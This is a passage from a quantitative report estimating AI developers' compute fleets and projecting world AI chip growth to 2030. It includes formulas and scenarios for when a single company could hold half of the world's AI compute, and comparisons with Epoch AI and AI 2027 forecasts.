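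We can roughly estimate the chance that one developer really had more compute than another by treating each range as a bell curve on a logarithmic scale and assuming that the errors are independent. On these assumptions, OpenAI had about a 60% chance of being ahead of DeepMind, so the order of the top two is very uncertain. DeepMind had about an 80% chance of being ahead of Anthropic, and Anthropic about a 70% chance of being ahead of Meta's AI division (own calculations).

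OpenAI's lead over Anthropic is more certain. The same calculation gives a probability of about 92% that OpenAI had more compute, and the true figure is probably higher because the errors in the two estimates aren't independent. Both estimates start from power figures and use similar assumptions about servers and Nvidia's chip mix, so a mistake in those assumptions would move both in the same direction. OpenAI had also raised about 50% more money than Anthropic in 2025. Epoch AI considers it almost certain that Anthropic had significantly less compute.

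SpaceXAI was almost certainly behind OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, because the top of its range is below the bottom of theirs. It was probably also behind Meta's AI division (over 90% likely), but this depends on the guess about how Meta divided its chips. If the division received only a third of them, its fleet would have been about the same size as SpaceXAI's.

The ranking could differ for research alone. OpenAI used about half of its compute, or roughly 900,000 H100e, for research and development, and Alphabet's spending suggests that DeepMind used about 1 million. Tom's Hardware calculates from the prospectus that training, research and internal use took at least 51% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2025 and at least 66% a year later. If the same shares of its chips went to this work, Anthropic had about 600,000 to 800,000 H100e for it at the end of 2025 (own calculation).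 Anthropic was therefore probably closer to OpenAI in research compute than in total compute.

### An estimate for Anthropic in mid-2026

Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026 and another $9.86 billion in the third quarter. Its fleet also grew quickly, but more slowly than its spending because Anthropic paid more for each chip. At the $1.22 per H100e-hour it paid at the end of 2025, the third-quarter spending would have bought an average of 3.7 million H100e (own calculation).

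That figure is far too high. According to the amended prospectus, $5.0 billion of the third-quarter spending went to "compute under short-term commitments", which costs significantly more than compute under multi-year contracts (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Anthropic did not disclose how much more.

SpaceX's contracts give some idea of the price. Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month from October 2026 for 110,000 GPUs, which Epoch AI converts to about 280,000 H100e, so the price is about $4.50 per H100e-hour. Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2. If Anthropic received only the roughly 280,000 H100e at Colossus 1, it would be paying about $6.10 per H100e-hour, and any chips at Colossus 2 would lower that price (own calculations). Anthropic's contract may also account for most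 of the $5.0 billion, since three months at the full fee come to $3.75 billion.

With $4.50 for short-term compute and $1.22 for everything else, Anthropic's average fleet in the third quarter was:

| Type of compute | Spending | Assumed price per H100e-hour | Average fleet (own calculation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-year contracts | $4.86 billion | $1.22 | 1.8 million H100e |
| Short-term commitments | $5.0 billion | $4.50 | 0.5 million H100e |
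| Total | $9.86 billion | | 2.3 million H100e |

Over half of the spending therefore bought only about a fifth of the compute. The 2.3 million total is an average for July to September, so Anthropic probably had less at the end of June.

Known additions suggest a lower limit of about 1.67 million H100e for Anthropic's compute. The company started 2026 with about 1.19 million, Project Rainier added about 200,000 in the first half of the year, and Colossus 1 added another 280,000. This total leaves out any new TPUs, chips from CoreWeave, and Anthropic's share of Colossus 2.

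We estimate that Anthropic was using about 2.0 million H100e on June 30, 2026, roughly halfway between 1.67 and 2.3 million. A plausible range is 1.6 to 2.5 million, which allows for prices of $1.00–1.50 under multi-year contracts and $3–6 for short-term compute. This range reflects our judgement about plausible prices, unlike Epoch AI's statistical 90% ranges.

If 25 million H100e were running worldwide in mid-2026, Anthropic's share would have been about 8%, up from 7% at the end of 2025. If the deployment lag was two quarters and only 20 million were running, its share would have been 10% (own calculations). Anthropic expects its use of short-term compute to keep growing in the near term, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3*, so its spending will probably keep growing faster than its fleet.

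SpaceXAI had 1.4 million H100e at its two sites in mid-2026. Subtracting Colossus 1 leaves about 1.1 million, or 4% of the world total. Anthropic's use of Colossus 2 would reduce this further, as will Google's lease from October. OpenAI's disclosed power figures stop at the end of 2025, and its plan to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026 does not show the size of its fleet.

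## Projecting how fast the world total will grow

How hard it is for one company to reach half of the world's AI compute depends on how many chips everyone else buys. The world total changes from year to year according to a simple equation:

next year's installed base = this year's installed base − retirements + spending on chips × compute per dollar.

Compute per dollar is the number of H100e that the average dollar buys. The totals in this section are for chips sold, as in Epoch AI's count. Because chips are deployed some time after they are sold, the total in operation is smaller, but it grows at the same rate as long as growth is steady.

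Epoch AI estimates how much buyers spent on each type of chip and what performance they got for it. The table converts those figures for 2025 into H100e (own calculation):

| Chip | Spending in 2025 | Price per H100e | Compute added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GB200 | $65 billion | $14,900 | 4.34 million H100e |
| Nvidia GB300 | $65 billion | $17,100 | 3.80 million |
| Nvidia H100 and H200 | $19 billion | $26,400 | 0.71 million |
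| Google TPU v6e | $9 billion | $4,500 | 2.04 million |
| Amazon Trainium2 | $4 billion | $6,000 | 0.73 million |
| All others | $34 billion | $16,800 | 2.03 million |
| Total | $196 billion | $14,300 | 13.7 million |

The GB300 provides fewer H100e per dollar than the GB200, because the two chips have the same peak 8-bit speed but the GB300 costs about $43,000 instead of $37,000. Epoch AI's performance figures for the GB300 needed an adjustment because they also depend on the number of bits in each operation, which makes the chip look about a third better value than the GB200.

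At $14,300 per H100e, a billion dollars bought about 70,000 H100e. The world total at the end of 2024 was about 6.5 million H100e, so with no retirements the equation gives

6.5 million − 0 + 196 × 70,000 = 20.2 million H100e,

which matches the estimate of 20 million for the end of 2025. This only checks the arithmetic, because both numbers come from the same sales data.

The same calculation for 2024 gives $120 billion of spending and 5.0 million H100e, at about $24,000 each. Spending grew by 63% in 2025, and better chips raised compute per dollar by 67%. These two increases contributed about equally to making the year's additions 2.7 times as large as in 2024 (own calculations).

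We can ignore chip retirements when the world total is growing fast, but not in a projection where growth slows down. If the total grows 2.5-fold a year, chips more than four years old make up less than 3% of it. At 1.5-fold a year, they make up about 20% (own calculation).

### Whether growth has slowed

Epoch AI fitted a trend to the chips sold each quarter from 2022 to 2025 and found growth of 3.3 times a year, with a 90% range of 2.7 to 4.1. The cumulative total of chips sold, measured in peak 8-bit operations, grew 2.6 times in the year to mid-2026. The lower figure doesn't necessarily mean growth has slowed, because it covers a different period and measures the cumulative total rather than quarterly sales.

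Growth in AI chip sales has slowed, but mostly after 2023, which was an exceptional year because ChatGPT had set off a rush for Nvidia's H100. Chip makers sold about 91,000 H100e in the last quarter of 2022, about 535,000 in the last quarter of 2023, and a little over 4 million in the last quarter of 2025. Quarterly sales therefore grew almost six times in 2023 and about 2.8 times a year over the next two years (own calculations). Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, gives 2.5 times a year since 2024. An older Epoch AI estimate, for Nvidia chips only, was 2.3 times a year since 2019.

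The total's growth has been catching up with this change. After a surge in additions, the total grows faster than additions do for a while because it started so small. Epoch AI estimates that the total tripled in 2025, when additions grew by a factor of 2.7. If additions keep growing by a factor of 2.5 a year, the total's growth will settle at the same rate, and a factor of 2.6 is already close to that.

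Growth may have slowed again in 2026, but this is less clear. Epoch AI sees some signs of a slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips. Measuring compute in H100e probably makes the lull look worse. Buyers who switch from the GB200 to the GB300 get more memory but no more 8-bit operations, so H100e doesn't capture most of the improvement.

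Measured by the Inference Performance Index, the world total grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. But chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added only 3.3 times as much inference capacity as those sold a year earlier, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*, so growth by the index should slow as well.

US trade data offer a check that doesn't depend on Epoch AI's sales model. According to the newsletter Understanding AI (2026), the United States was recently importing large computers, a category that includes most AI servers, at an annual rate of over $500 billion, up from $200 billion a year earlier. That is at least a 2.5-fold increase in dollars. The category also includes computers without AI chips, and higher prices may explain some of the increase, but the figures show no clear sign of a sharp slowdown.

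If quarterly sales stay on their trend, chip makers will have sold about 49 million H100e by the end of 2026, or 2.4 times as many as a year earlier (own calculation).

### How much money goes into chips

Understanding AI reports that Meta, Amazon, Oracle, Google and Microsoft spent $230 billion on capex in the third quarter of 2026, 118% more than a year earlier. Their capex in the first nine months of the year equalled 2.3% of US GDP, up from 1.33% in 2025. The newsletter found no precedent in the 20th century and says only the railroad boom after the Civil War may have been comparable.

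Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows spending of $241 billion for 2024, $416 billion for 2025 and $777 billion for 2026. Analysts expect $1.1 trillion in 2027 and almost no growth after that, with $1.2 trillion in both 2028 and 2030 and slightly less in 2029.

These forecasts have recently been much too low. In January 2026, analysts expected about $485 billion for the year, and by July they expected about $730 billion, according to Reuters figures in The Next Web (2026). The final number will probably be about 60% above the January forecast. The forecasts may be flat after 2027 because analysts expect the boom to end, or because few of them have made detailed forecasts that far ahead.

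Only part of this money buys chips. In 2025 the five companies spent roughly $106 billion on Nvidia chips, TPUs and Trainium2, about a quarter of their capex. Even in a data center built only for AI, chips are just under half the cost. One gigawatt of IT power runs about 480,000 GB200s, which cost about $18 billion, while the whole data center, including the chips, costs $38 billion (own calculations).

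To project the world total, it is easier to compare chip spending worldwide with the hyperscalers' capex. Chip spending equaled 50% of that capex in 2024 and 47% in 2025. If it stays at 47%, capex of $777 billion in 2026 implies about $365 billion of chip spending. At the late-2025 price of $13,700 per H100e, that would buy 27 million H100e and bring the world total to about 47 million (own calculations). The sales trend gave 49 million, so the scenarios below start from 48 million at the end of 2026, midway between the two.

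#### When capex exceeds cash flow

For years, most hyperscalers could pay for their data centers out of operating cash flow, the cash a business generates before it invests. Epoch AI calculated that their combined capex was growing about 70% a year and their cash flow only 23%, so capex would catch up with cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. On these trends, Google's parent company Alphabet would reach that point in early 2027 and Meta in the third quarter of 2027. Both reached it sooner. Understanding AI reports that by the third quarter of 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta and Oracle were all spending more than their operating cash flow, Google for the first time in its 22 years as a public company.

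A company in this position can keep building if it borrows, sells shares or leases. FactSet (2026) said the hyperscalers were doing all three by July. Alphabet raised $85 billion by selling shares, according to The Decoder. All five companies remain profitable because accounting rules spread the cost of a data center over its useful life.

But the pace of construction now depends on whether investors keep funding it. They are already heavily exposed. Analysts expect the five companies to account for 52% of all capex in the S&P 500 by 2028, up from 30% in 2025 and 13% in 2020, according to S&P Global (2026). Investors also show some signs of fatigue. OpenAI raised $11 billion in its most recent funding round after hoping for $30 billion. But Understanding AI cites an Exponential View estimate that AI revenue across the industry reached a yearly rate of $345 billion in October 2026, 4.2 times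 as much as a year earlier. Lenders and shareholders have less reason to pull out while revenue keeps growing this fast.

A loss of outside funding would slow growth but not stop it. If the hyperscalers' capex could grow only as fast as their cash flow has, by 23% a year from $777 billion, it would reach nearly $1.8 trillion in 2030 (own calculation), well above what analysts expect for that year. The financing problem is therefore most serious in the next year or two, when capex is rising much faster than cash flow. It would get worse if the cash flow depended on AI customers who ran out of money.

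### What a dollar will buy

Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar has grown 49% a year since 2023, with a 90% range of 36% to 66%. Growth was only 6% a year until mid-2024, but then performance per dollar roughly doubled in a year as Blackwell chips replaced Hoppers. Epoch AI uses a more cautious 30% a year in its projections of H100e.

Even 30% is not guaranteed every year. The price of an H100e fell from about $16,200 in the first quarter of 2025 to about $13,700 in the third, then stayed flat in the fourth as the GB300 took over from the GB200 (own calculation).

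Newer chips cost more partly because they have more memory. Epoch AI estimates that the GB300's extra 100 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory attached directly to AI chips, raise its price by about $6,000. This assumes memory costs $15 per gigabyte and Nvidia keeps its usual profit margin of 75%. If the price of memory doubled, those 100 gigabytes would cost buyers another $6,000, and a fixed budget would buy about 12% fewer GB300s (own calculation). The reduction would be larger if we counted the rest of the chip's memory. Nvidia could absorb some of the increase by accepting a lower margin, but it has little reason to when its customers are competing for supply.

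Google's TPUs lower the average price of compute. An H100e of TPU v6e costs less than a third as much as an H100e of GB200, so the average dollar buys more compute if TPUs gain market share. But part of this price gap exists because the TPU prices are what Google pays Broadcom, and an outside customer would probably pay more.

### Chips, memory, power and permits

However much companies spend, chip production and power supply limit how fast the world's total AI compute can grow. Each limit allows a different rate of growth.

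#### Chip production and packaging

TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips and joins them to their memory using an advanced packaging process called CoWoS. According to VoxBooster, a blog that credits its figures to TSMC and the trade publication Digitimes, CoWoS capacity will reach 120,000–140,000 wafers (silicon discs that each hold many chips) a month by the end of 2026, and customers want more than this. The blog is a weak source, so what follows is only a rough guide.

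If each wafer fits about 15 Blackwell-sized chips, 130,000 wafers a month would be enough for 23 million chips a year, or 59 million H100e. That is about twice the additions we expect for 2026, and would let the world total grow about 2.2 times in 2027 (own calculation). The true limit is probably somewhat lower, because not every wafer goes to AI chips and some chips are defective.

Chip makers can get around this limit by making each chip more powerful. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom shipped about 65% more TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but the total compute in those shipments doubled. New packaging capacity also takes effect fairly quickly. Epoch AI assumes that a chip's parts may be used the quarter before the chip is sold, so packaging lines that open at the end of 2026 should raise sales in early 2027.

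#### High-bandwidth memory

VoxBooster, citing the research firm TrendForce and the memory maker SK hynix, reports that manufacturers have sold all the high-bandwidth memory they can make in 2026, and that the market for it will grow by 58% to $54.6 billion. If chip sales could grow only as fast as memory sales, annual additions would rise from 13.7 million to about 22 million H100e in 2026, and the world total would grow about 2.1 times.

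Sales have already grown faster than that. Chip makers sold about 11 million H100e in the first half of 2026, twice as many as in the first half of 2025 (own calculations). Either the memory forecast is too low, or a larger share of new compute comes from chips that need less memory.

Memory may still be the tightest limit for Nvidia, because the GB300 needs more of it per H100e than the GB200 does. Memory for 2026 is sold out, so the shortage can't ease before 2027. When it does, the effect on prices may matter more than the effect on volumes, because a shortage mostly raises the price per chip.

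#### Electricity and grid connections

We expect buyers to add 28 million H100e in 2026. At Blackwell efficiency, this compute would need about 23 gigawatts of IT power, roughly as much as all the AI chips sold before 2026 need together (own calculation).

Power needs grow more slowly than compute because each generation of chips does more work per watt. OpenAI's compute per megawatt grew 34% a year between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. If compute per megawatt grows at that rate worldwide, doubling the world's compute each year requires 1.5 times as much power each year, and tripling it requires 2.2 times as much (own calculations).

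The largest sites have grown at the faster of these rates. Epoch AI found that the record for power capacity at a single data center has doubled every 10 months since mid-2024, which means it grows by a factor of 2.3 each year. But that record shows what one determined company can do at one site, while the world total depends on dozens of sites getting power at the same time, often from the same grids.

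A data center of a gigawatt or more takes about two years to build, according to Epoch AI, so most of the large sites that will open by the end of 2028 must already be under construction or about to start. For example, Meta expects its Hyperion site to hold 3.7 million H100e by January 2028, over twice as many as the largest site today. Future projects may take longer than two years, because that figure presumably covers only developers who secured power and leaves out those still waiting for a grid connection. Electricity therefore seems less likely to limit growth in 2027 than in 2029 or 2030.

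#### Permits and local opposition

American politics could affect the world total because the United States holds more than 70% of the world's AI compute. Chip Briefing's *Weekly* described protests over the environment, electricity prices and water in many American communities before the November 2026 elections. Many candidates then campaigned against data centers, and the Democrats won both houses of Congress. The new majorities take office in January 2027 and plan to make AI regulation a priority, according to Understanding AI.

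If Texas or another state pauses approvals but exempts sites already under construction, the pause mostly removes capacity that would have opened at least two years later. Developers can also move to another state or country, though they may lose time.

How much local opposition slows growth depends on how many projects it delays. Suppose the world total is doubling every year and opposition delays a quarter of the new American capacity for 2028 by one year. The world total would then be about 9% lower at the end of 2028, having grown about 1.8-fold that year instead of doubling. If every project in the world were a year late, the total would be half as large on any given date (own calculations). Local opposition would therefore have to spread very widely to have as much effect as a fall in spending.

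### Three scenarios to 2030

The three scenarios start from the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 and assume that this total multiplies by an average of 1.5, 2 or 3 each year until the end of 2030. The rates have to be averages because 2026 is almost over, and a constant rate of 1.5 would put the total at 30 million at the end of the year. Chip makers had already sold more than that by the middle of the year.

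Each scenario reaches 48 million H100e at the end of 2026 and then grows at a steady rate. An H100e costs $13,700 in 2026, and compute per dollar improves by 30% a year after that. The last row shows the result if the hyperscalers' capex followed the analysts' forecasts and worldwide spending on chips equaled 47% of that capex. We calculated all the figures ourselves and did not subtract retired chips.

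| Scenario | Average growth, 2025–2030 | Growth needed after 2026 | Sold by end of 2030 | Chip spending in 2027 | Chip spending in 2030 | IT power, end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 1.5 times a year | 1.3 times | 152 million H100e | $170 billion | $180 billion | 40 GW |
| Middle | 2 times | 1.9 times | 640 million | $460 billion | $1.5 trillion | 160 GW |
| Fast | 3 times | 3.2 times | 4.9 billion | $1.1 trillion | $16 trillion | 1,200 GW |
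| Analysts' capex forecasts | 1.8 times | 1.7 times | 370 million | $520 billion | $560 billion | 90 GW |

The slow scenario requires something close to a crash, with chip spending falling to about half its 2026 level and staying there. This could happen if disappointing revenue led investors to stop funding new data centers. If spending instead stayed flat at $365 billion a year and compute per dollar kept improving by 30% a year, the total would still reach about 260 million H100e. With flat spending, the total would end up near 150 million only if compute per dollar didn't improve at all. If chips last five years, the 20 million sold by the end of 2025 would also be retired by 2030, leaving about 132 million.

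The middle scenario requires spending to keep rising after 2027, when analysts expect it to level off. Buyers would spend $1.5 trillion on chips in 2030, which corresponds to hyperscaler capex of about $3.1 trillion, or 10% of today's US GDP. If compute per dollar improved by 49% a year, chip spending of about $850 billion would be enough in 2030. Capex would then be about $1.8 trillion, close to what the hyperscalers could fund from cash flow if it kept growing 23% a year. In either case, AI revenue would have to grow several times over. Packaging capacity seems sufficient for the 44 million H100e that this scenario adds in 2027. Whether there would be enough power is more doubtful, because the industry would have to bring about 50 GW of new IT capacity online in 2030 alone.

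In the fast scenario, buyers would spend as much on chips in 2027 as analysts expect the hyperscalers to spend on everything. TSMC would need to package chips with about 104 million H100e that year, nearly twice what its capacity at the end of 2026 could handle with Blackwell chips. By 2030, chip spending would be about a seventh of today's world output, and AI data centers would need as much power as a billion American homes. Even if chips improved faster, at 49% a year, chip spending in 2030 would be over $9 trillion. Epoch AI thinks growth of 4 times a year would be feasible only if AI dramatically sped up economic growth. The world total tripled in 2025, but tripling for four more years in a row would require a very different economy.

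The world total will most likely fall between the slow and middle scenarios, probably nearer the middle one. The analysts' capex forecasts imply a total of 370 million H100e if compute per dollar improves by 30% a year, about 210 million if it doesn't improve, and about 520 million if it improves by 49%. If capex exceeded the forecasts by 60% every year, as it probably will in 2026, the total would be about 560 million, still slightly below the middle scenario. In these cases, the total grows by an average factor of 1.6 to 2 a year, so a company that doubled its compute every year until 2030 would probably gain some share, but not much.

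## Calculating when one company would pass half

A company gains share only while its compute grows faster than the world's. To estimate when it would pass half, we need its current share, its growth rate, and a growth rate to compare it with. The comparison rate can be for the world total, which includes the company, or for its rivals alone, and this choice can change the estimated date by years.

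### Two formulas, two dates

Suppose a company has a share s of the world's AI compute and multiplies its own compute by g each year. If the world total multiplies by w each year, whatever the company does, then

share after t years = s × (g/w)^t.

The company reaches half after

t = ln(0.5/s) ÷ ln(g/w) years.

OpenAI used about 11% of the compute running worldwide at the end of 2025. If its compute quadrupled each year and the world's tripled, its share would multiply by 4/3 each year. It would reach half after 5.3 years, in spring 2031.

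Now suppose that the rivals' compute multiplies by r each year, and the world total is whatever the company and its rivals add up to. The number that multiplies steadily is then the company's compute divided by its rivals':

company ÷ rivals after t years = s/(1 − s) × (g/r)^t.

The company passes half when this ratio reaches 1, which takes

t = ln((1 − s)/s) ÷ ln(g/r) years.

OpenAI starts with 11% of the total, which is 12% as much compute as everyone else combined (0.11/0.89). It has to grow 8.1-fold relative to its rivals, which takes 7.3 years if their compute triples each year. That moves the date to spring 2033.

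The table follows both cases year by year (own calculations). The company grows 4 times a year throughout.

| Year | Share if the world grows 3 times a year | Rivals' growth that year in this case | Share if rivals grow 3 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 2.9 times | 14% |
| 3 | 26% | 2.8 times | 23% |
| 5 | 46% | 2.5 times | 34% |
| 6 | 62% | 2.1 times | 41% |
| 7 | 82% | 1.4 times | 48% |
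| 8 | over 100%, impossible | none possible | 55% |

The fixed-world formula implies that rivals slow down. The company takes a growing part of a total that it cannot enlarge, so less remains for everyone else, and by the eighth year the formula no longer works. The fixed-rivals formula instead treats every chip the company buys as one that nobody else would have bought, so the world's growth speeds up from 3.1 to about 3.5 times a year.

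Which assumption is better depends on how quickly chip production can respond to demand. As long as manufacturers are selling all the memory they can make, chips that go to OpenAI mostly come at the expense of rivals like Google or Meta, so the fixed-world formula is more accurate. Over five years or more, factories can expand to meet a large customer's orders, so the fixed-rivals formula seems safer for distant dates.

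Both dates depend only on the ratio of the company's growth to the world's. A company whose compute grew 2.67-fold a year while the world total doubled would also need 5.3 years. This matters because the world total is unlikely to keep tripling every year. If it did, about 5 billion H100e would be running when OpenAI reached half (own calculation).

### The share of new chips a company needs

Growth rates can hide how much a company would have to buy. Suppose the world total grows G-fold over some period, with today's total counted as 1, and nobody retires any chips. The world then adds G − 1. The company needs G/2 at the end and already has s, so it must obtain G/2 − s. As a fraction of everything the world adds, that is

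required share of new capacity = (G/2 − s)/(G − 1).

Here G is the factor by which the world's AI compute grows over the whole period. If that compute triples every year, G is 3 after one year, 9 after two and 27 after three. A company that starts with 11% needs about 70% of all added compute to reach half within one year, 55% to do it within two, and 52% within three.

The same formula can be written as

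1/2 + (1/2 − s)/(G − 1).

To reach half, the company needs half of the new chips, plus enough to make up for its current shortfall. As G rises, that shortfall becomes small compared with what the world adds. If G is below 2(1 − s), the required share exceeds 100%, so the company could not reach half even by buying every new chip. For a company with an 11% share, that is the case if the world total grows less than 1.78-fold.

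The next table applies the formula to the world-total scenarios, which start from 48 million H100e sold by the end of 2026 and run to 2030 (own calculations).

| Scenario, end of 2026 to end of 2030 | World's growth | Starting from 0% | Starting from 11% | Starting from 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 3.2-fold | 73% | 68% | 62% |
| Analysts' capex forecasts | 7.7-fold | 57% | 56% | 54% |
| Middle | 13-fold | 54% | 53% | 52% |
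| Fast | 102-fold | 50.5% | 50.4% | 50.2% |

In the middle scenario, a company with a quarter of the world's AI compute would need 52% of new chips to pass half, and a company with none would need 54%. A current lead therefore matters very little when total compute is growing fast, except by helping a company buy future chips. It matters more in the slow scenario, where a company starting with none would need a share of new chips 11 percentage points higher than one starting with a quarter.

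We can also turn the formula around. A company that takes a constant share f of additions reaches half once the world total has grown by a factor of

(f − s)/(f − 1/2).

A company that starts with 11% of the world's AI compute and takes 60% of all new capacity would pass half once the world total had grown 4.9-fold, which takes 2.3 years if the total doubles annually. If it took 55% of new capacity, it would need 8.8-fold growth, or 3.1 years. A company that starts below half and never takes more than half of new capacity will never pass half (own calculations).

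This makes a company's share of new capacity a useful early sign that it is heading for a majority. In the example where OpenAI quadruples its compute each year and its rivals triple theirs, OpenAI gets 16% of new chips in the first year. It starts getting more than half when its share of the world total is about 40%, almost a year and a half before it reaches a majority (own calculations).

Retiring old chips lowers the share of new chips the company would need, because old chips account for most of any shortfall. If every chip in use today were retired by the end of the period, the company would need half of the chips bought during the period. A company can also gain share by buying or renting existing chips, as Anthropic did with Colossus 1. Epoch AI cautions that long-term contracts already commit much of the world's cloud compute, so more deals like this could be difficult and expensive.

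### Epoch AI's two-developer illustration

In May 2026, Epoch AI used the fixed-world formula to show how quickly OpenAI and Anthropic could absorb the rest of the world's AI compute. It assumed that the two together started with a 20% share and quadrupled their compute each year while the world total tripled. Their share would double in about two and a half years and reach roughly 80% within five.

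The arithmetic is right, since 20% × (4/3)⁵ is 84%. But in the fifth year, OpenAI and Anthropic would have to take about 95% of all new AI chips, and everyone else's compute, including what Google uses for search and advertising, could grow by only 28%. If everyone else's compute kept tripling each year instead, the two developers would have 51% after five years (own calculations).

Epoch AI calls the illustration naive and uses it to argue that such growth cannot last. Once the two developers had acquired most of the available compute, they could grow only as fast as total chip production. The illustration also combines two companies, and neither would have a majority if they split their compute evenly. Each would have 42% after five years by Epoch AI's method, or 26% if rivals' compute kept tripling.

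Data from 2025 give the growth ratio some support. OpenAI's compute grew 4.5 times that year, while the compute running worldwide grew about 3.4 times, assuming a deployment lag of one quarter, which gives a ratio of 1.3 (own rough calculation). But one year is weak evidence for a five-year projection, and Epoch AI says there is too little data to treat the difference as a stable trend.

### Tripling laboratories in a doubling world

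In a more dramatic projection from late summer 2026, the power capacity of the leading laboratories triples every year while the world's only doubles. The AI Corner, a newsletter, credits this calculation to Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, and presents it as if 54 gigawatts in 2028 were the combined total for OpenAI and Anthropic.

The original is Dwarkesh Podcast's *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*. In the transcript, the interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, proposes the tripling and doubling. His figures for each laboratory are 2 gigawatts at the start of 2026, 6 at the end of that year, 18 at the end of 2027 and 54 at the end of 2028. The two would then have 108 gigawatts together, which he rounds to 100.

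OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 18% of the world's running compute at the end of 2025. If their compute triples each year while the world's total doubles, as the fixed-world formula assumes, their share grows by a factor of about 3.4 in three years, to 61% at the end of 2028. If their rivals' compute doubles each year instead, they reach only 43% (own calculations). The podcast's title is therefore true only under the fixed-world formula.

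Dylan Patel answered with forecasts of how much power the world will add, so we can check the tripling directly. The last column is this report's own calculation.

| Year | Two laboratories' power if it triples | World's new capacity, by Dylan Patel's forecast | Share of new capacity needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 4 to 12 GW | 30 GW | 27% |
| 2027 | 12 to 36 GW | 50 GW | 48% |
| 2028 | 36 to 108 GW | 70 GW | 103% |

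For 2026 and 2027, these shares match his estimates of about 30% and 40–50%. In 2028, the laboratories would need more new capacity than he expects the whole world to add. He said they would have to take 70–80% of new capacity that year, and he doubted that they could. He asked whether Google, Meta and Amazon would sell that much compute, and how high prices would have to go. Earlier in the conversation, he had said he saw nothing to stop the two laboratories from controlling most of the world's usable compute by late 2028.

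Even with 70–80% of the new capacity in 2028, the two companies would have 85–92 gigawatts. Dylan Patel agreed that the world would have over 200 gigawatts by then, so they would hold at most about 46% of the power. He expects their share of the computing to be larger, because more of their chips would be new. If chips added from 2026 on do three times as much work per watt as older ones, the low end of his range, the two would have 49–54% of the computing. Measured in H100e, where the gain from Hopper to Blackwell is only about 1.8 times per watt, they would have 47–51% (own calculations).

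The world total in this projection is also uncertain. The projected additions of 30, 50 and 70 gigawatts sum to 150, so a total of 200 implies that the world already had at least 50 gigawatts at the start of 2026. Epoch AI's figures for chip sales imply about 17. The 50 gigawatts may include cooling or older data centers that Epoch AI leaves out. If the world started with 17 gigawatts, the same additions would give the two laboratories 51–55% of the world total in 2028 (own calculation).

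Dylan Patel's forecast for 2026 also requires fast growth. He expects both companies to pass 5 gigawatts by the end of the year, counting the chips Amazon uses to run Claude for its own customers. Anthropic was probably using about 2 million H100e in mid-2026, which is a little over 2 gigawatts at its late-2025 efficiency (own calculation), so it would have to more than double its power in six months.

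A combined majority for two companies in 2028 is therefore possible only if they buy most of the world's new chips that year. In the same projection, at 3 to 2, OpenAI alone would go from 11% to only 37% by the end of 2028 under the fixed-world formula, and would pass half in autumn 2029. If its rivals doubled, it would reach 29% by the end of 2028 and pass half in early 2031 (own calculations).

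### What AI 2027 forecast in April 2025

*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) made an earlier projection that can be compared with what happened. It is the computing-power supplement to AI 2027, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It projected that the world's total compute would grow by a factor of 2.25 a year and reach 100 million H100e by the end of 2027. The leading company's share would grow by a factor of about 1.5 a year, so the company's compute would grow by a factor of 3.4 a year. This is the fixed-world formula with the share's growth as an input.

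In Dean's scenario, the leading company, which he assumes to be OpenAI, uses 6% of the world total in early 2025, 9% around the end of that year, 14% from April 2026 to March 2027, and 20% at the end of 2027. The leader stays well below half even though the scenario is built around one company pulling ahead. Dean models a single leader because he expects a lead in AI development to compound, but he says this is relatively uncertain and that the leader's figures could describe the top one to three companies.

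| | Dean's figure | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| World total, end of 2024 | 8.5 million H100e | about 6.5 million |
| World total, end of 2025 | 18 million | 20 million |
| World total, end of 2026 | 40 million | about 48 million |
| OpenAI's compute, end of 2024 | 460,000 | 384,000 |
| Leading company's compute, around the end of 2025 | 1.6 million (9% of 18 million) | 1.74 million (OpenAI) |
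| Google's additions in 2025 | 2.2 million | 3.6 million |
| xAI's additions in 2025 | 1.3 million | about 0.4 million |

Dean's forecast for the leading company, OpenAI, was very good, partly because his errors offset each other. OpenAI had 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025, within 10% of the forecast, and its share was 9% of all chips sold or 11% of those running. Dean overestimated the starting compute of both OpenAI and the world but underestimated their growth. In 2025, OpenAI's compute grew by a factor of 4.5 instead of the 3.4 he expected, and the world's by about 3 instead of 2.1 (own calculations).

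Dean's forecasts for individual companies have been less accurate, so the world total seems easier to forecast than which company will get the chips. He expected Google's share to fall from 21% at the end of 2024 to 18% at the end of 2027, because it already had plenty of compute and less reason to expand. Google's share rose to a quarter within a year. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Memphis sites grew from about 167,000 to 554,000 H100e during 2025. Dean had expected xAI to buy more than three times as many chips that year as it apparently added at those sites, and to own 9% of the world's compute by the end of 2027.

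The AI Futures Project graded its own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). It found compute growth "mostly on pace", with a possible exception for the largest single training run, while progress across all its quantitative measures ran at about 65% of the predicted speed. It also judged the race to be closer than predicted, with the top American developer perhaps zero to two months ahead instead of three to nine. OpenAI had about the share of compute that the scenario gave its leading company, but not the predicted lead.

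Dean does not extend his growth rates beyond 2027. If we do, a company with 20% of AI compute at the end of that year would pass half in early 2030, or in spring 2031 if its rivals' compute grew by a factor of 2.25 a year (own calculations). Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects shares for world regions to 2031, but it draws heavily on Dean's work, so it does not independently support these growth rates.

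### How uncertain the date is

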